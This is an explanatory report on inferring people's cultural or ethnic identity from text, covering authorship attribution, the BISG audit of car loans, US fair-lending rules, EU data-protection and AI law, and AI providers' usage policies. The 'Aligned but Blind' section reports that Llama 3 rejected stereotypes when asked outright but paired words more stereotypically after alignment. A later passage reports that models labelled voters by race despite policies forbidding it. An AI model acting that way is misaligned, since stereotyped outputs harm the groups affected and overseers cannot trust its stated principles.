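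The guidelines include a trial on IDTraffickers, an earlier study that linked escort advertisements to identify possible human traffickers. That study masked phone numbers and email addresses, and it warned the police not to rely on its results alone as evidence. But it described no way to correct a wrong attribution and no procedure for human review. It also didn't examine the ad writers' demographic characteristics, so nobody could tell whether the system made more mistakes about some groups than others.

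Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* ruling, judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence should consider factors such as its error rate, whether the method has been tested and reviewed, and how widely scientists accept it. Traditional authorship attribution often falls short of this standard, which limits it to suggesting leads. A guess that a ransom note's author speaks Hindi should have to meet at least the same standard. An error rate measured on exam essays would not be enough, because a ransom note is shorter and its author may be disguising their style.

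It also matters who suffers from the errors. *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* documents a tendency to pick someone from the true author's demographic group. If a Polish immigrant wrote the note but was not on the suspect list, another Polish immigrant might therefore be more likely to be accused. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025) also warns that institutions could misuse such results to justify "automatically preempting groups of candidate authors". The experiments in that paper did not use demographic information, so this warning is the researchers' own caution rather than an experimental finding.

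The attribution guidelines are also voluntary, and their stated purpose is to raise awareness, not to serve as a checklist. Human review, one of their main recommendations, takes time, and reviewers can overlook mistakes or bring their own prejudice. An investigator who already suspects someone may also put too much trust in a computer result that supports the suspicion.

### Guesses that users can see and switch off

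The most permissive limit lets a chatbot guess a user's cultural identity as long as the user stays in control, as participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted. This mainly prevents harm from hidden mistakes, such as years of recommendations for a religion the user doesn't practise.

With current methods, a company could more easily promise not to store or share a guess about a user's identity than promise that a name or dialect would never influence an answer. It can delete a stored note that a user is Hindu, but the cues to the user's religion remain in the conversation. Telling models to ignore a user's background often had little effect, and steering their internal signals towards "no information" sometimes made stereotyped answers more common.

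### The case for classification: car loans

The strongest reason to classify people is that discrimination can go undetected without group data. In 2013, the US Department of Justice and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, used BISG to investigate Ally, a large car lender. Ally set a base interest rate for each loan but let car dealers add to it. The agencies concluded that Black borrowers had paid on average 0.29 percentage points more than white borrowers, with smaller gaps for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty.

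On a five-year loan of $20,000 at 5%, an extra 0.29 percentage points costs about $160. A borrower would hardly notice this and could not compare her rate with other people's. The dealers need not have intended this pattern, and each could have given a plausible reason for each price. It appeared only when someone compared thousands of loans by race.

Ally's files did not record borrowers' race, because federal rules generally prohibit lenders from asking about it except for mortgages. The authorities estimated it from surnames and addresses, using a method called BISG. Lenders objected that BISG overcounted Black borrowers. Its errors can also make a racial gap look smaller, as they did for North Carolina voters.

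Ally's case also shows how a group estimate can lead to judgments about individuals. The authorities could estimate the average gap without knowing any one borrower's race, because a 60% probability that a borrower belongs to a group can still contribute to an average. But to compensate borrowers, they had to decide whether each one would receive a payment.

Mortgage lenders record applicants' race, which makes disparities easier to find. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites evidence that applicants of colour were still more likely to be refused a mortgage in 2023, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents plaintiffs in a case about lending, so this is one side's account. But neither side could check the claim directly if lenders didn't record race.

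The same reasoning applies to health and hiring. A hospital can't tell whether it misses more heart attacks in one ethnic group unless someone records or estimates its patients' ethnicity. An employer needs the same information about applicants to tell whether its screening software rejects more people from that group.

### What American lenders still have to fear from such an audit

BISG remains legal, but a gap it reveals now has less legal force in American lending. The Ally case relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and disparate impact, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* defines as liability for practices that look neutral but adversely affect a protected group. A lender could traditionally defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business reason.

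In April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives its effective date as 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in the spring that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An average gap in interest rates, estimated from surnames, does not provide such evidence.

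The bureau says the new rule clarifies what the Act has always required, but the rule's opponents dispute this in court. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026) describes a case that two nonprofit organisations and two consultancies filed in Washington on 27 May. The consultancies have a commercial interest, because banks hire such firms to look for violations. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another case in Massachusetts on 29 October. A commentator in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* adds that the bureau often could not quantify the rule's costs and benefits because it lacked the data.

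The rule changes only the bureau's regulation, so judges may still read the Act differently. Housing is also covered by a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted to allow disparate-impact claims, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). An unexplained racial gap in mortgage lending could therefore support a federal claim, while the same gap in car loans might not.

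The new rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. A lender that finds a gap in its own data therefore has less freedom to close it with a programme for the affected group, but it can still change the policy that caused the gap.

### Is it neutral to ignore identity?

An audit uses identity to examine past decisions. Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a chatbot should consider identity while it writes an answer. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher argued in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (February 2026) that it sometimes must, because ignoring identity is also a position with consequences.

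Their argument starts from the fact that a chatbot must decide what is relevant before it can answer. Suppose a parent describes a child's behaviour and asks whether to seek an assessment for autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Gender affects how children express distress, how teachers interpret it and how readily adults refer them to a specialist. If the chatbot leaves gender out, it may repeat the mistakes that have led specialists to overlook some children. Similarly, a polite way to reject a business offer in Italy may not work in Japan or Iran.

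Dunivin and colleagues think developers have a reason to prefer silence about identity. A stereotyped answer can embarrass a company at once, whereas the unhelpful answers a model gives when it overlooks people's circumstances are spread over many conversations. So the safest product for the company treats everyone as a generic individual. But what a model treats as generic comes from its training text, so the culture most common there can become the default.

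One proposal is "bias negotiation", in which a model decides case by case whether identity matters and leaves that decision open to challenge. The model would consider which identities might be relevant, explain what it is taking into account, ask for missing information, and express uncertainty in its answer. For example, when answering a parent's question about a daughter, it could explain that adults sometimes overlook signs of autism in girls and ask what her teachers have noticed, without assuming that this has happened to her.

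The researchers interviewed several existing chatbots and analysed the conversations to see whether they can do this. The chatbots often described group differences as tendencies and invited users to correct them. They also avoided difficult trade-offs, applied principles inconsistently and resorted to general statements about fairness. These interviews show that a chatbot can describe a careful approach, but they are much weaker evidence that it would take that approach when a user simply asks for help with an email.

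Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer experimental evidence in *Aligned but Blind* that blindness to race can backfire. They compared Meta's Llama 3 before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model's answers more helpful and acceptable. In some of their 9,232 prompts, they asked the model directly whether it agreed with a stereotype, for example that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". In others, they only asked it to pair the words.

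Alignment reduced agreement with the stated stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in the pairing task, the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give about 50%. The researchers examined the activations of a smaller Llama model and found that, after alignment, it mostly represented "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours. They suggest that safety training takes effect only when the model detects that a prompt is about race.

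The researchers tested this by replacing the activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". In the smaller model, the biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This method reduced bias by adding an identity signal, unlike the film study described earlier, which subtracted one to reduce group-based recommendations.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the model took "black" to mean a colour and paired it with guilt because of expressions such as "blacklist" and "black market", not because of associations with Black people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, which clearly refer to people, the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that alignment changed how the model handled an ambiguous word, but weaker evidence that alignment made the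 model more prejudiced against Black people. The practical problem remains if a user asks about race in words the model doesn't recognise as racial.

The opposing worry is that a model encouraged to consider identity will use it where it is irrelevant. In earlier experiments, models given a pupil's race offered more praise and less useful criticism, and models told that a distressed person was Muslim sometimes attributed the distress to the person's religion. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge this danger and warn that careless references to identity risk essentialism.

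Survey data can show how often identity is relevant to a question. On 49 of the 214 questions in Tan and colleagues' study of Singapore, every subgroup had the same most common answer. A model that adjusted those answers to a user's ethnicity would invent a difference between the groups' typical views. But on religious values, the subgroups disagreed on all 12 questions. Neither always considering identity nor always ignoring it would suit both kinds of question.

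The disagreement depends largely on whether a model can tell when identity matters. The evidence so far gives reason to doubt that it can. The models in Chen and colleagues' comparison exaggerated group differences, and a model that does this would be unreliable at deciding when to mention them.

### Inferred identity under European data protection law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from processing personal data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, and research under a law that provides suitable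 safeguards.

Nationality, language and caste are not on the list. So a record that someone is an Indian citizen is not automatically sensitive, but a record that they are Gujarati reveals their ethnic origin, and a record that they are Jain reveals their religion.

The main ruling on inferred data is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). It concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which the authorities published declarations of private interests online. These could name a spouse or partner, from which readers might work out someone's sexual orientation. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Publication of Public Sector Workers' Sensitive Data* explains that the court disagreed with its adviser, the Advocate General, and held that information revealed by "comparison or deduction" also counts as sensitive.

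Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* applies the ruling to every category in the article, including ethnic origin and religion. On that reading, a company that runs a classifier on its customers' surnames and stores the label "Kurdish" for some of them is processing sensitive data, even though no customer stated their ethnicity. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a classifier's frequent errors don't exempt the company using it.

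The scope of this limit is less clear. Almost any list of names could reveal somebody's ancestry, and if every such list were sensitive data, ordinary record-keeping would become very difficult. A firm that keeps names to address letters has a better argument that its list is not sensitive data than one that analyses names to label ethnicity. A chatbot that uses a name to choose recommendations but stores no label falls between the two.

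The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous totals, but it does apply to labelling the individuals counted in them. A researcher who publishes only each ethnic group's share of voters still needs a legal basis for labelling each voter. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, and generally requires safeguards where it permits such decisions.

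### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation covers only some cultural-identity classification. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not name ethnic origin or nationality. The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

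Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. A name and the contents of an email are not normally biometric. The ban could apply to a system that infers a caller's race from the sound of her voice, but probably not to one that reads a transcript of the same call. The European Commission drew a similar line in its 2025 guidelines on the Act's separate ban on recognising emotions at work and in schools. Under those guidelines, that ban covers analysing how someone types but not analysing written text.

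Writing style could arguably count as a behavioural characteristic too, particularly if a system uses it to recognise an individual author. That argument is harder to make for a surname or a mention of Diwali, so text classification seems to fall mostly outside this ban, though still within the GDPR.

The Act also treats many systems as high-risk because of their purpose, including systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk whether it infers their ethnicity from names or never considers ethnicity.

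These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the fields above, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act also has a grace period for some systems already on the market when the duties begin.

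The bans added by the amendment cover sexual images made without consent and material showing child sexual abuse, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. Another change is more relevant to identity, and it loosens the rules. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, on conditions that included deleting the data afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for this kind of processing. European law thus accepts part of the case for classification, since a developer may sometimes need to know who belongs to a group to find out whether a system treats that group worse.

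White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amendment as part of a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The package also includes changes to the GDPR, which follow a separate legislative path. The July regulation did not change the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

### What model providers prohibit

Companies that offer language models set limits in their usage policies, which differ in how directly they address inference from text. The policies change often, so the table gives the date or model version of each one.

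| Policy | Relevant limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Prohibits classifying individuals by personal traits or behaviour, including inferring sensitive attributes |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Prohibits using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion, and requires human review for some high-risk uses |
| Google, December 2024 | Prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment and housing without human supervision |
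| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Prohibits inferring sensitive or demographic information about individuals without a legal right to do so |

OpenAI's and Meta's wording covers inferences from a surname as well as from a photograph. Anthropic's limit on inferring race follows the AI Act's focus on biometric data, so it does not clearly cover inferences from a name in a spreadsheet, though the company's general privacy rules might. Google's limit concerns decisions about people more than guesses about their identity. On that wording alone, it applies more clearly to an employer who lets a model reject applicants than to a political scientist who estimates the ethnicity of voters.

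A broad prohibition can also hinder audits. A charity that wants to know whether landlords reject tenants with African names may need to infer sensitive attributes from thousands of applications, which OpenAI's wording forbids. Meta's condition about legal rights is more permissive, but the charity has to work out what the law allows in each country.

The policies don't reliably determine what the models do. Gemini and Claude Haiku labelled voters by race when researchers asked, though Haiku often abstained. A company that runs its own model can at least look for misuse and close accounts, as OpenAI did with the user who wanted help tracking Uyghurs, but Meta can't do this when people run Llama on their own computers.
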